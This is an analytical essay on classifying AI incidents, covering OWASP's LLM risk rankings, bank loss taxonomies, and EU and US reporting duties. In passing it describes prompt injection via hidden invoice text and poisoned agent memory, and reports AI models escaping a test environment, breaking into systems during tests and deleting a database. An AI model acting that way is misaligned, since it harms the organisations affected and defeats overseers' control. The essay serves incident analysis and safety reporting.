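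Three language models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, each read every record and chose one of 20 entries or "out of scope". The entries were the ten from OWASP's 2025 list, six candidates for addition, and four narrower risks that the group later folded into broader ones. Lambros and Wilson had the most confidence in a label when all three models agreed and the least when each chose a different entry.

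One reviewer, the project's author, then produced an answer key for 1,200 incidents. The reviewer labelled each incident from its text alone, then looked at the three models' votes and made a final decision. The first label differed from the models' consensus in 75 per cent of incidents, and the final label differed in 553, or 46 per cent. If the 75 per cent figure covers all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer at least 347 times after seeing it. Some of those switches probably corrected oversights, but they also make the key less independent of the models than the blind first step suggests.

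### Precision and recall

Suppose a classifier files ten records under prompt injection, and eight of them belong there. Its precision for that category is 8/10, or 80 per cent. If 16 records in the whole collection belong there, the classifier has found half of them, so its recall is 8/16, or 50 per cent.

Precision in the study ranged from 93 per cent to 13 per cent.

| Entry | Precision | Main reason |
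|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection; supply chain | 93% each | Their definitions separate them fairly well from other entries |
| Cross-modal safety bypass | 44% | It overlaps with misinformation and weaponised abuse |
| Compositional fine-tuning alignment subversion | 33% | The figure rests on a single check and could be anywhere from 3% to 78% |
| Hidden context exposure | 31% | It overlaps with prompt injection |
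| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 13% | The classifier confuses it with data and model poisoning |

A category can also have low precision because it is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false labels can make up most of the measured share of a rare category. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 records concern vector weaknesses, and a classifier finds nine of them but wrongly adds 60 of the other 990. It has correctly excluded about 94 per cent of those 990, but only 9 of the 69 records it labelled belong in the category, a precision of 13 per cent.

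### Which way to correct a count

Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model to correct each count for classifier error, but their explanation is inconsistent. One passage says that entries with low precision get "large upward corrections", while another describes a downward correction for records that the classifier wrongly included. Simple arithmetic settles the direction:

corrected count = reported count × precision ÷ recall

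In the first example, this gives 10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 16, the true number. Low precision lowers the corrected count, and low recall raises it. If a classifier puts 100 records under vector weaknesses with a precision of 13 per cent, only 13 of them belong there. With a recall of 50 per cent, the corrected count would be 26. It would exceed the original 100 only if recall were below 13 per cent.

A study in another field illustrates the downward correction. In *AraCrypto-ML*, Bessghaier, Rouine and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 10,000 Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency and checked 1,000 of them against human labels. Of those 1,000, the model labelled 232 as promotional, while the human labels marked 141. The model was right about 126 of its 232, which gives a precision of 54 per cent and a recall of 89 per cent.

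To correct the share in all 10,000 posts, they used the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its standard form:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of posts outside the category that the model leaves out, here 753 of 859, or about 88 per cent. The formula lowers the promotional share from 23.9 to 15.0 per cent.

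The OWASP correction rests on much weaker evidence for the AIAAIC records. Nobody checked the classifier's precision on them, so the model starts from an assumed average of 50 per cent. For 16 of the 20 entries, it also assumes an average recall of about 1 per cent. With those averages, the simple formula would count each reported incident as about 50 (0.5 ÷ 0.01). The full model produces wide ranges because it treats both values as highly uncertain, but its central estimates still depend on untested assumptions.

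### Hidden context exposure and prompt injection

Hidden context is material that the model receives but the user is not supposed to see, such as the developer's instructions. An attacker may get the model to reveal those instructions and then use them to write a more effective injection. Lambros and Wilson found that many real incidents involve both, so the two entries are hard to separate in practice even though their definitions are distinct.

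The 31 per cent precision for hidden context exposure therefore combines two kinds of error. In some records, the label may have been false because the model exposed nothing. In others, the label may have been true because the model did expose its instructions, but it was counted as wrong because the form allowed only one category and the reviewer considered prompt injection a better fit.

These errors call for different remedies. A better classifier would help with false labels, but when a true label was passed over in a tie, a developer investigating the incident still needs to know that the instructions leaked. The answer key has only one final label per incident, so it can't be used to count each kind of error. However, Lambros and Wilson published the reviewer's first label, the models' consensus and the final decision separately. A second person could count the errors of each kind by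 going through the disputed records and marking every taxonomy entry that applies.

### One deepfake, three entries

A political deepfake video fits three risk categories. It counts as misinformation because its content is false, as weaponised abuse because someone made it to do harm, and as cross-modal safety bypass because the attack uses video.

An invented collection of 220 incidents shows how this overlap affects the counts. The collection includes 100 deepfakes that fit all three entries. Of the other 120 incidents, 40 are only misinformation, 60 only weaponised abuse and 20 only cross-modal bypass. The classifier sorts those 120 correctly. It files 80 of the deepfakes under misinformation, 15 under weaponised abuse and 5 under cross-modal bypass, while the reviewer files all 100 under weaponised abuse.

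| Entry | Incidents that fit | Classifier's count | Reviewer's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 140 | 120 | 40 |
| Weaponised abuse | 160 | 75 | 160 |
| Cross-modal bypass | 120 | 25 | 20 |
| Total | 420 | 220 | 220 |

More incidents fit weaponised abuse than misinformation, but misinformation ranks first because the classifier tends to choose it when an incident fits more than one category. This inflates the misinformation count relative to the other two categories, even though every incident labelled misinformation fits that label.

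Correcting for precision and recall does not solve this. Measured against the reviewer's labels, the classifier's precision for misinformation is 40/120, or 33 per cent, and its recall is 100 per cent. The formula therefore reduces the count from 120 to 40, which matches the reviewer's count but misses 100 of the 140 incidents that fit the category. The correction replaces the classifier's way of breaking ties with the reviewer's. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that their model cannot correct for ambiguity that human reviewers also found hard to resolve.

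Lambros and Wilson attribute the 863 records under weaponised abuse to a broad definition that includes AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes. This may not explain the count as well as they suggest. AIAAIC supplied only 342 records in total, so at least 521 of the 863 must come from the vulnerability databases, which mostly describe software flaws. The voting models also placed 2,394 records out of scope. The paper's examples of these include biased hiring tools and mistaken face recognition, but at least 2,052 of them must also come from the vulnerability databases. Someone would need to read a sample from each group to know what it mainly contains.

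### What kappa measures

Cohen's kappa is calculated from the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, and the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

Suppose two people sort 100 records into prompt injection and hidden context exposure. Each files 70 under injection and 30 under exposure, and they agree on 80. If they had sorted at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 58, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

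Annotators can have a good overall kappa and still barely agree on one category. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled how organisations responded to AI incidents. Their kappa was 0.76 overall but only 0.17 for measures against conflicts of interest.

Two raters can reach a perfect kappa even when categories overlap. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer and the author independently gave 20 AI incidents the same labels, for a kappa of 1.00, though the engineer had flagged four as ambiguous. In one borderline case, an error by a Waymo car, both chose the class that matched the named cause, while elsewhere both chose by the consequence. They agreed because they resolved the ambiguity in the same way, and a single-label record would not show that the ambiguity existed.

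Some studies include a rule for choosing between overlapping categories. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), when annotators disagreed over an incident with several possible categories, they chose the category most prominent in the incident and in the engineers' discussion of it. A rule like this should raise kappa, but the final label still omits the other categories.

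### The experts' ranking and the incident ranking

The best-known kappa in the OWASP study measures agreement between two rankings of risks, not between annotators. One ranking comes from a survey of about 29 practitioners and the other from the corrected incident counts. Lambros and Wilson used a weighted kappa, which penalises small differences in rank less than large ones, and left out three entries whose records came almost entirely from one kind of source.

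For the remaining 17, kappa was 0.20 (90 per cent interval −0.16 to 0.57), so agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to moderate. Five entries differed most.

| Entry | Experts' rank | Incident rank (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of MCP tools | 7 | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) |
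| Weaponised abuse | 17 | 8 (3–15) |

Expert and incident rankings could differ even if every label were correct, because experts also consider threats that have barely reached public databases. Lambros and Wilson explain the low incident ranks of memory poisoning and MCP exploitation this way. A low kappa between the rankings is therefore not direct evidence of bad labels.

According to OWASP's list, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, fewer successful prompt injection attacks reach public databases because "teams fight injection hard". In RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), Lambros instead argues that the databases undercount prompt injection. A CVE record describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, but prompt injection often has no faulty version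 and no patch. Lambros concludes that the low kappa, a measure of agreement, reflects the categories rather than the experts.

The single-label rule may also have lowered the count for prompt injection. When an injected instruction makes a model leak data, a classifier can file the case under sensitive information disclosure, so it isn't counted as prompt injection. Shifat and colleagues labelled 100 software advisories, and most of those with prompt injection had at least one other label. The 93 per cent precision for prompt injection does not rule out an undercount, because precision covers only the records that received the label. Recall would not reveal it either if the reviewer filed the same cases under disclosure.

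The method puts the expert vote and the incident data on a common scale, then gives the vote 75 per cent of the weight in the final ranking and the incident data 25 per cent. A risk that scores 1.5 on the vote and −0.5 on the incident data would get 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 1.0. Prompt injection can therefore stay near the top despite its low incident rank. The vote alone determines the position of the three entries left out of the kappa calculation. The heavy weight on the vote limits the damage from bad labels, so a stable final list is weak evidence that the labels are good.

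Misinformation, which rose from ninth to seventh in the published list, covers both an agent that acts on a wrong answer and a forged video of a politician, though the two need very different safeguards. This makes the label easy to misread. Lambros and Wilson attribute much of the misinformation count to deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation, which someone usually creates deliberately, and their ranking does not measure cost. Yet *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by the security company Mend.io, takes the incident data to mean that the most expensive failures have "no attacker in them at all".

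### Whether a stable ranking answers the objection

Lambros and Wilson tested whether the incident ranking depended on the classifier by using a baseline classifier separate from the three-model vote. The voting models could choose "out of scope", and did so for 2,394 records, but the baseline assigns every record to one of the 20 entries.

On the 1,200 incidents in the answer key, the baseline's ranking of the entries had a Spearman correlation of 0.918 with the key's ranking. This measure compares only order, and ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five, for example, gives 0.9. When the researchers reweighted the key to match the full collection's mix of categories, the correlation rose to 0.971.

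None of the four other language models tested under rules fixed in advance produced a reliably better ranking than the baseline. Combining models didn't help either, with an estimated gain of 0.009 (95 per cent interval from −0.032 to 0.050). This is good evidence that the order of the entries doesn't depend on the quirks of one classifier, and a list that ranks broad risks needs little more than the order.

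It is weaker evidence about what a stronger classifier would do. The four models scored between 0.691 and 0.744 on balanced accuracy, the study's main measure, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. All four scored below the baseline's 0.863. Three appear to be the same models that voted on the labels. All four date from 2024 or 2025, and models that were far more capable existed by the time the list came out.

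Rank correlation can also be high when many labels are wrong. About 38 per cent of the incidents in the key, or roughly 456, are out of scope. The baseline mislabels all of them, so at most 62 per cent of its labels can match the key, yet it puts the entries in nearly the right order. Errors can cancel out in the counts. If a classifier files 50 injection cases under hidden context exposure and 50 exposure cases under injection, both counts are still correct even though 100 records are mislabelled.

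Correction cannot restore a category that the classifier never uses. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI systems that check other AI systems' work, one checker reported no defects in a set of conversations, so the usual correction formula had no positive results to scale up. The OWASP baseline has the same problem because it never uses the label "out of scope". One of the newer models recognised 49 per cent of out-of-scope incidents, an advantage that matters more to someone reading individual records than to someone ranking risks.

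In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) found a similar difference between totals and individual records when they used a language model to look for signs of mental ill health, addiction and homelessness in nearly 3,000 UK police logs. After extensive human review and statistical correction, they could estimate how common each was, but the model still made frequent and unpredictable errors on individual logs.

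The larger problem is that the answer key also has one label per incident. The 0.918 shows that the baseline and the reviewer produce similar rankings when both must choose one entry, but not whether that choice left out something important. If both had filed all 100 deepfakes in the invented collection under weaponised abuse, they would have agreed perfectly, and both would have missed 100 of the 140 cases of misinformation.

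Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which people rate an AI system's output, for example as toxic or not, and more than one answer can be reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, they proved that even if raters make no mistakes, their single choices are not enough to work out which other answers they also considered reasonable, unless the form has an option for every such combination. The same reasoning applies to incident records. A hundred records labelled "prompt injection" could all involve only injection, or they could all involve hidden context exposure too. In the paper's simulations, forcing a single choice also led to underestimates of how common a property was, though the size of that effect may differ for incident records.

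A second reviewer would show how much the labels depend on one person's judgement, a problem that allowing several labels does not solve. Bessghaier and colleagues let their two annotators choose several labels, and the two still disagreed on 399 of 1,000 posts. The corrected share of educational posts was 12.7 per cent with the first annotator's labels as the key and 24.0 per cent with the second's. The language model matched the final key on 85 per cent of the posts where the annotators agreed, but on only 44 per cent of those that a third person had to settle. Lambros and Wilson recognise that relying on one reviewer is the central limitation of their study, and nobody can tell how much it affected their results until someone else labels the same incidents.

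### A test on 46 agentic incidents

Lambros and Wilson also classified 46 incidents involving agents, which OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had collected separately. Their method reproduced 26 per cent of the existing labels, or about 12 of the 46. They describe this as modest agreement and treat it as corroboration, not proof. With so few incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 40 per cent.

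Choosing at random among 20 entries would match a single existing label about 5 per cent of the time, so the method did better than chance. But a company that used it to route reports about its agents would send most of them to a different category from the one OWASP's curators would have chosen.

Overlap can explain part of the mismatch. If an incident fits two categories equally well and two careful people each pick one at random, they will agree only half the time. Records in the Agent Incident Registry have 2.14 codes on average, so if these 46 incidents were similar, overlap alone might reduce agreement to about half. Agreement was only 26 per cent, which suggests that there was another cause as well. The classifier may have made ordinary mistakes, or a list written for language-model applications may not suit failures in which an agent takes the harmful action.

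## When one category per incident is useful

Giving each incident a single category is better for some purposes, especially when someone has to add up money, assign work or meet a legal deadline. It still leaves out causes, and two careful people may choose different categories for the same incident.

### What a single category makes easier

When each incident has only one category, the category counts add up to the total number of incidents, so a category with ten of a company's 40 incidents makes up a quarter of the total. This matters even more for financial losses, because a loss listed under two categories can be mistaken for two losses.

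A single category can also give each report one owner, who brings in other teams as needed. If a report goes to the security, finance and legal teams at once, each may assume that another team is handling it. For this purpose, the category doesn't have to name the main cause, as long as the report reaches someone who can act on it.

Broad, stable categories also make it possible to track trends over many years. A company that has sorted its losses into "fraud" and "system failure" for ten years can compare this year's losses with the first year's, even though it had no agents then. By contrast, the ASI codes have existed only since December 2025, and MITRE updates ATLAS monthly.

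Coders also make fewer decisions when each record gets one code. For the 451 in-scope records in the Agent Incident Registry, they make 451 decisions, compared with 4,510 if they mark each of the ten ASI codes yes or no. The reduction in work is smaller than that, because choosing the best of three codes that all fit can take longer than accepting all three.

All these advantages depend on rules that lead different coders to the same category. Banks have worked under such rules for years.

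### Seven event types for bank losses

Operational risk is the risk that a bank loses money through failed processes, people or systems, or through outside events such as fraud. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, divides these losses into seven event types. The definitions below come from its *OPE25 Standardised approach*, and the agent failures are invented examples.

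| Event type | What it covers | Agent failure that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Deliberate fraud or rule-breaking that involves an insider | An employee uses an agent to hide trades |
| External fraud | Deliberate fraud or theft by a third party | Hidden text in an invoice diverts a payment |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law, including discrimination | A recruitment agent rejects applicants because of their ethnicity |
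| Clients, products and business practices | Unintentional or negligent failures towards clients, and faulty products | An agent recommends unsuitable investments |
| Damage to physical assets | Damage from natural disasters or other events | An agent turns off the cooling in a server room |
| Business disruption and system failures | Interrupted business and failed systems | An agent takes the bank's payment system offline |
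| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed transactions and processes | An agent pays the same supplier twice |

The types in this list describe what happened to the bank, whatever the technology, so prompt injection is not one of them. Leaving out the technology helps the types last. The European Banking Authority kept all seven types in its 2025 taxonomy and added 26 narrower categories below them, according to ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy*. A bank can therefore add detail and still compare its totals over the long term.

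Many larger banks have a financial reason to count each loss only once. Their capital requirement depends partly on a "loss component", which is 15 times their average annual operational loss over ten years. A loss of €1 million raises the average by €100,000 and the loss component by €1.5 million. If a bank recorded the same loss under two event types and added the two entries together, the component would rise by €3 million, and the bank might have to hold more capital than it should.

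The Basel Committee also rules out a less obvious kind of double counting. If a bank sets aside €1 million for a lawsuit and settles it a year later for €1.2 million, it records only the additional €200,000 in the second year, so the total is €1.2 million.

A bank must also group losses that have a common trigger or root cause into one event. Suppose the property company in the invoice fraud were a bank, and the €7,000 payment had gone through as well as the €18,000 one. Each loss would fall below the €20,000 threshold at which banks must normally include an event, but together they would form one €25,000 event, which the bank would have to include.

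The seven types still overlap for agents. The Basel Committee lists "model errors" under clients, products and business practices, "model / system misoperation" under execution, delivery and process management, and "software" under business disruption. An agent that makes a wrong trade for a client could fit any of the three. Banks have to document their criteria for allocating losses, so consistent classification comes from those criteria as much as from the list.

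Banks must describe what caused each event as well as record its type, with more detail for larger losses. Climate risks can lead to losses of several types, and the committee suggests flagging every loss that has one as its root cause. A bank could similarly flag losses that involved an AI agent without changing its totals for the seven event types.

### One event, several causes and every impact

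In 2026 Andrea Politano adapted this approach to agents in Safety Margins' *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, part of a newsletter series on operational risk. The taxonomy divides each incident into causes, a risk event and impacts. Causes may overlap, so an analyst can record several, using the ASI codes as a starting list. Each incident gets exactly one risk event, which is what the agent did wrong. The analyst also records all significant impacts on the business.

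Politano objects to risk registers that list prompt injection as a risk, because the real risk to the company is the unauthorised payment or data access that follows. Separating the cause from the event also assigns responsibility. Engineers and security staff own the technical causes, and the business unit that runs the agent owns the event.

The €18,000 payment would look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
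|---|---|
| Causes | Goal hijack (ASI01); tool misuse (ASI02); memory poisoning (ASI06); misplaced human trust (ASI09); no rule that staff must phone the contractor |
| Risk event | Unauthorized execution |
| Impacts | Loss of €18,000; possible dispute with the unpaid contractor |

This keeps far more information than a single ASI code would. A chart of events counts the incident once, and an engineer can still find the poisoned memory.

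Choosing the event is harder than the table suggests. In one of Politano's examples, an agent pays a refund to someone who exploited its weak identity checks. Politano classifies this as "external fraud" but describes the event as a transaction "that was not properly authorized", which would also fit "unauthorized execution". The invoice fraud fits both for the same reason. Politano gives tie-break rules for two other pairs of events but not for this one, so a company would have to write its own.

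### When nobody knows whether there was an attacker

Under one of the two rules, an incident counts as "unauthorized execution" if adversarial input redirected the agent, and as "autonomous policy violation" if the agent exceeded its limits without outside manipulation. The rule works for both the invoice fraud, which involved an attacker, and the Replit deletion, which did not.

The rule for choosing a category fails when the evidence is missing. Suppose an agent updating a supplier list reads 30 web pages and then deletes 400 records. The company kept a log of the deletions but no copies of the pages, some of which have since changed. One page may have contained a hidden instruction, or the model may have misunderstood its task. The company knows what the agent did but not why, so it can't apply the rule.

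A few incidents in which it is unclear whether there was an attacker can change which category ranks first. Suppose agents exceeded their authority in 20 incidents, of which eight involved a known attacker, seven involved none, and five are unclear. If staff count the unclear cases as attacks, unauthorized execution leads autonomous policy violation by 13 to 7. If they count only the known attacks, autonomous policy violation leads by 12 to 8.

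The rule also weakens the separation of cause and event that makes the scheme useful, because an attacker's presence is part of the cause but determines the event category. Politano argues elsewhere in the article that the operational risk is the unauthorised action, whatever triggered it. A simpler scheme would have one event, such as "action outside the agent's authority", and a separate field recording whether an attacker was present: yes, no or unknown. The event count would then stay the same if investigators later found the missing page.

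The rule for data is easier to apply. An incident counts as exfiltration if data leaves the organisation's trust boundary, and as leakage if data reaches the wrong person inside it. A log of where the data went is often enough to choose between the two, even if nobody knows why the agent sent it.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

A legal trigger is a condition that creates a duty to report, so it needs a yes-or-no answer for each event. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's incident or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

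- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must report immediately, and the final deadline depends on the incident's outcome.

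| Serious incident | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

As of December 2026, these deadlines are law, but they probably bind almost nobody. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and does not list Article 73 among the exceptions. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Until they apply,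 it is hard to see which providers Article 73 could cover. Most systems already on the market when the rules start will come under them only if their design changes significantly.

Once the rules apply, a provider won't be able to avoid them by dividing an agent's work into harmless-looking parts. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines assess an agentic system as a whole.

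The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a test of causation that suits failures with several causes. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have, even if it was not the main cause. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the duty to report remains. But the draft would exclude incidents due to unexpected user errors, so a provider could still dispute a case in which a reviewer approved something obviously wrong.

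Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the event reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report even this one. A yes-or-no category can therefore be as hard to apply as a longer list.

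### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, it defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
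- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The developer has 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, adopts the same definition. An earlier version set much higher thresholds for harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

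The fourth event does not require actual harm, so California can learn of some dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt. The EU's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already occurred.

### One event with two triggers, or none

The table applies these definitions to failures already described and to two invented ones. It assumes that the EU's high-risk rules have taken effect.

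| Event | Article 73 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| The €18,000 invoice fraud | Probably not, since an invoice agent is unlikely to be high-risk | No |
| Replit's deletion of a database | Probably not, for the same reason | No |
| The Claude models' break-ins during tests | Probably not, though Article 55 might apply | Probably not, since nobody died or was injured and Anthropic attributed the behaviour to recklessness, not deception |
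| A recruitment agent rejects applicants by ethnicity in four countries | Yes, within 15 days, or 2 if it is also a widespread infringement | No |
| A power-grid agent destroys a substation and a worker dies | Yes, within 2 days for the disruption and 10 for the death | Only if a frontier developer lost control of its model and this caused the death |

The substation case shows how a single category can cause a missed deadline. If the company's form allows only one kind of harm, staff will probably choose "death", because it is the worst. They may then plan to report within ten days, although the grid damage requires a report within two. It is safer to ask about each trigger separately and follow the shortest deadline. The provider can submit an incomplete first report and add to it later.

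One event can also trigger reporting duties under several laws. A power company may have to report the same failure under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have also had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The EU plans a single entry point for incident reports, but White & Case (2026) expects this to have limited benefit because the entry point would not cover every applicable law.

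The AI Act avoids some duplicate reports by giving another law precedence. For AI systems in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights infringements, since providers report other harm under the rules for devices. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that financial firms already reporting under DORA, the EU law on digital resilience in finance, also file an AI Act report only for fundamental-rights incidents. This saves work but distorts the statistics, because a chart of Article 73 reports would show no deaths from AI medical devices even if there were many.

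Under the Digital Omnibus, one category, based on who developed the system, is enough to determine the single recipient of some incident reports. If the same company developed both a high-risk agent and the general-purpose model behind it, the company will generally report to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. If the company built the agent on another company's model, it will usually report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred.

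An event that meets no reporting trigger may never reach a regulator, even if it reveals a serious weakness. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law, which defines frontier models by the resources used to train them, is poorly suited to agents. They recommend criteria based on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting. They also want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model, because the developer of an openly available model may never learn of its failures. Until these changes are made, counts of legal reports will be a poor measure of how often agents fail.

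### What official forms ask about causes

Four official or proposed reporting forms differ in how they handle causes.

| Form | Questions about causes |
|---|---|
| European Commission, high-risk systems (draft) | What went wrong and the likely cause, in free text; possible root causes in the final report |
| European Commission, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Root causes, contributing factors, safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and patterns of near misses |
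| OECD | Whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor; categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error; failures in the data, model or system |
| CSET | Detailed categories of causes from the outset, supported by technical documents such as model cards |

The details of the first form come from the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), and the details of the second come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The table's entries for the OECD and CSET follow Sidhu and colleagues.

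The draft form for high-risk systems has eight tick boxes for the kind of incident, such as death or harm to property, but none for causes. A provider could describe every cause of a compound failure in the text field. An authority that wanted to count the incidents involving excessive permissions would have to read and classify every description itself. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative answers.

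The OECD's categories are easier to count and include human contributions that a technical list might omit. But two days after a power failure, a provider may only be able to guess which categories apply. The Commission's approach is better for a first report, and categories like the OECD's would be more useful in the final one, after investigators have examined the evidence.

The Commission's draft form also has a field for whether the provider has already reported the incident under another law, and to whom. This could help authorities avoid counting the same incident twice.

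### Double counting

The usual objection to recording several causes for an incident is that the incident is then counted more than once. Whether this is a problem depends on which total is being calculated, as three invented incidents show.

| Incident | Loss | Causes, primary label first |
|---|---|---|
| A | €100,000 | Prompt injection; excessive permissions |
| B | €50,000 | Excessive permissions |
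| C | €30,000 | Prompt injection; inadequate oversight |

The total loss is €180,000. There are several ways to divide it by cause.

| Cause | Share of incidents | Losses in incidents with this cause | Losses by primary label | Losses split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 67% | €130,000 | €130,000 | €65,000 |
| Excessive permissions | 67% | €150,000 | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Inadequate oversight | 33% | €30,000 | €0 | €15,000 |
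| Sum | 167% | €310,000 | €180,000 | €180,000 |

The shares of incidents add up to more than 100 per cent, which is harmless as long as nobody treats them as parts of a whole.

Sums of money need a stricter rule. Let ℓᵣ be the loss in incident *r*, and let *x*ᵣᵢ be 1 if the incident has cause *i* and 0 if it does not. The total loss and the losses in incidents with cause *i* are then

*L* = Σᵣ ℓᵣ and *L*ᵢ = Σᵣ *x*ᵣᵢℓᵣ

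The total *L* counts each incident once, however many causes it has. Each *L*ᵢ is also valid, but their sum counts the loss from incident A twice. A company should therefore calculate its total by adding up losses by incident, not by cause.

Splitting each loss equally among its causes produces the right total but can mislead someone choosing a safeguard. If incident A needed both of its causes, removing either one would have prevented the whole €100,000 loss, not half of it. If the same holds for incident C, tighter permissions could have saved up to €150,000 and protection against prompt injection up to €130,000. Both together could have saved at most €180,000, because either one would have prevented the same €100,000 loss in incident A.

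The losses by primary label also add up correctly, but they make tighter permissions look worth only €50,000. If each incident has both a primary label and a full set of causes, as in the registry, the finance department can use the primary labels for a chart that adds up, and engineers can use the full set to decide what to repair.

Recording the full set takes more work, so a company could follow the Basel Committee and ask for more detail about larger losses. But if the threshold depended only on money, staff could leave out the causes of the stopped €7,000 payment, even though the €18,000 loss had the same causes.

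## Recording several labels on separate axes

A company that wants to record every cause of an incident can let staff tick multiple boxes on its existing list or have them answer several separate questions about each incident. Both methods produce multi-label records, but the ticked boxes are much harder to interpret later.

### A list of tags or a set of questions

Suppose two clerks tag the €18,000 invoice fraud from a list that includes prompt injection, excessive permissions and financial fraud. One ticks prompt injection and excessive permissions, and the other ticks prompt injection and financial fraud. All of these tags are correct, but the first clerk recorded only causes, while the second recorded a cause and the outcome. A later reader can't tell whether the first clerk rejected "financial fraud" or never considered it.

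With separate axes, both clerks must record how the incident began, which existing weaknesses contributed and what harm followed, so they no longer have to choose between prompt injection and financial fraud.

Two answers to the same question can still overlap. For example, a third-party tool with an instruction hidden in its description fits both supply chain compromise and MCP / plugin abuse in Microsoft's taxonomy. Coders could separate the two by answering one question about who supplied the component and another about which channel the instruction arrived through. But every extra question takes time, so at some point it is faster to let coders give two answers to the same question.

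*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) lists three dimensions of risk in the AI Vulnerability Database: security, ethics and performance. An agent that leaks medical records may fail on both security and ethics, so the dimensions work as separate yes-or-no questions but not as options in a menu that allows only one choice.

### AgentDoG's three axes

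*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents models that read the log of an agent's run, judge whether the agent behaved safely and diagnose what went wrong. The paper classifies risks on three axes. It criticises lists that put prompt injection beside unauthorised access, because only prompt injection describes where a risk comes from.

| Axis | Question | Possible answers | Answer for the invoice fraud |
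|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Where did the risk come from? | 8 | Indirect prompt injection |
| Failure mode | How did the agent go wrong? | 14 | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action |
| Real-world harm | What harm followed? | 10 | Financial and economic harm |

Choosing one category on each of the three axes gives 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 possible kinds of failure, compared with only 32 when choosing a single label from a flat list of the same categories.

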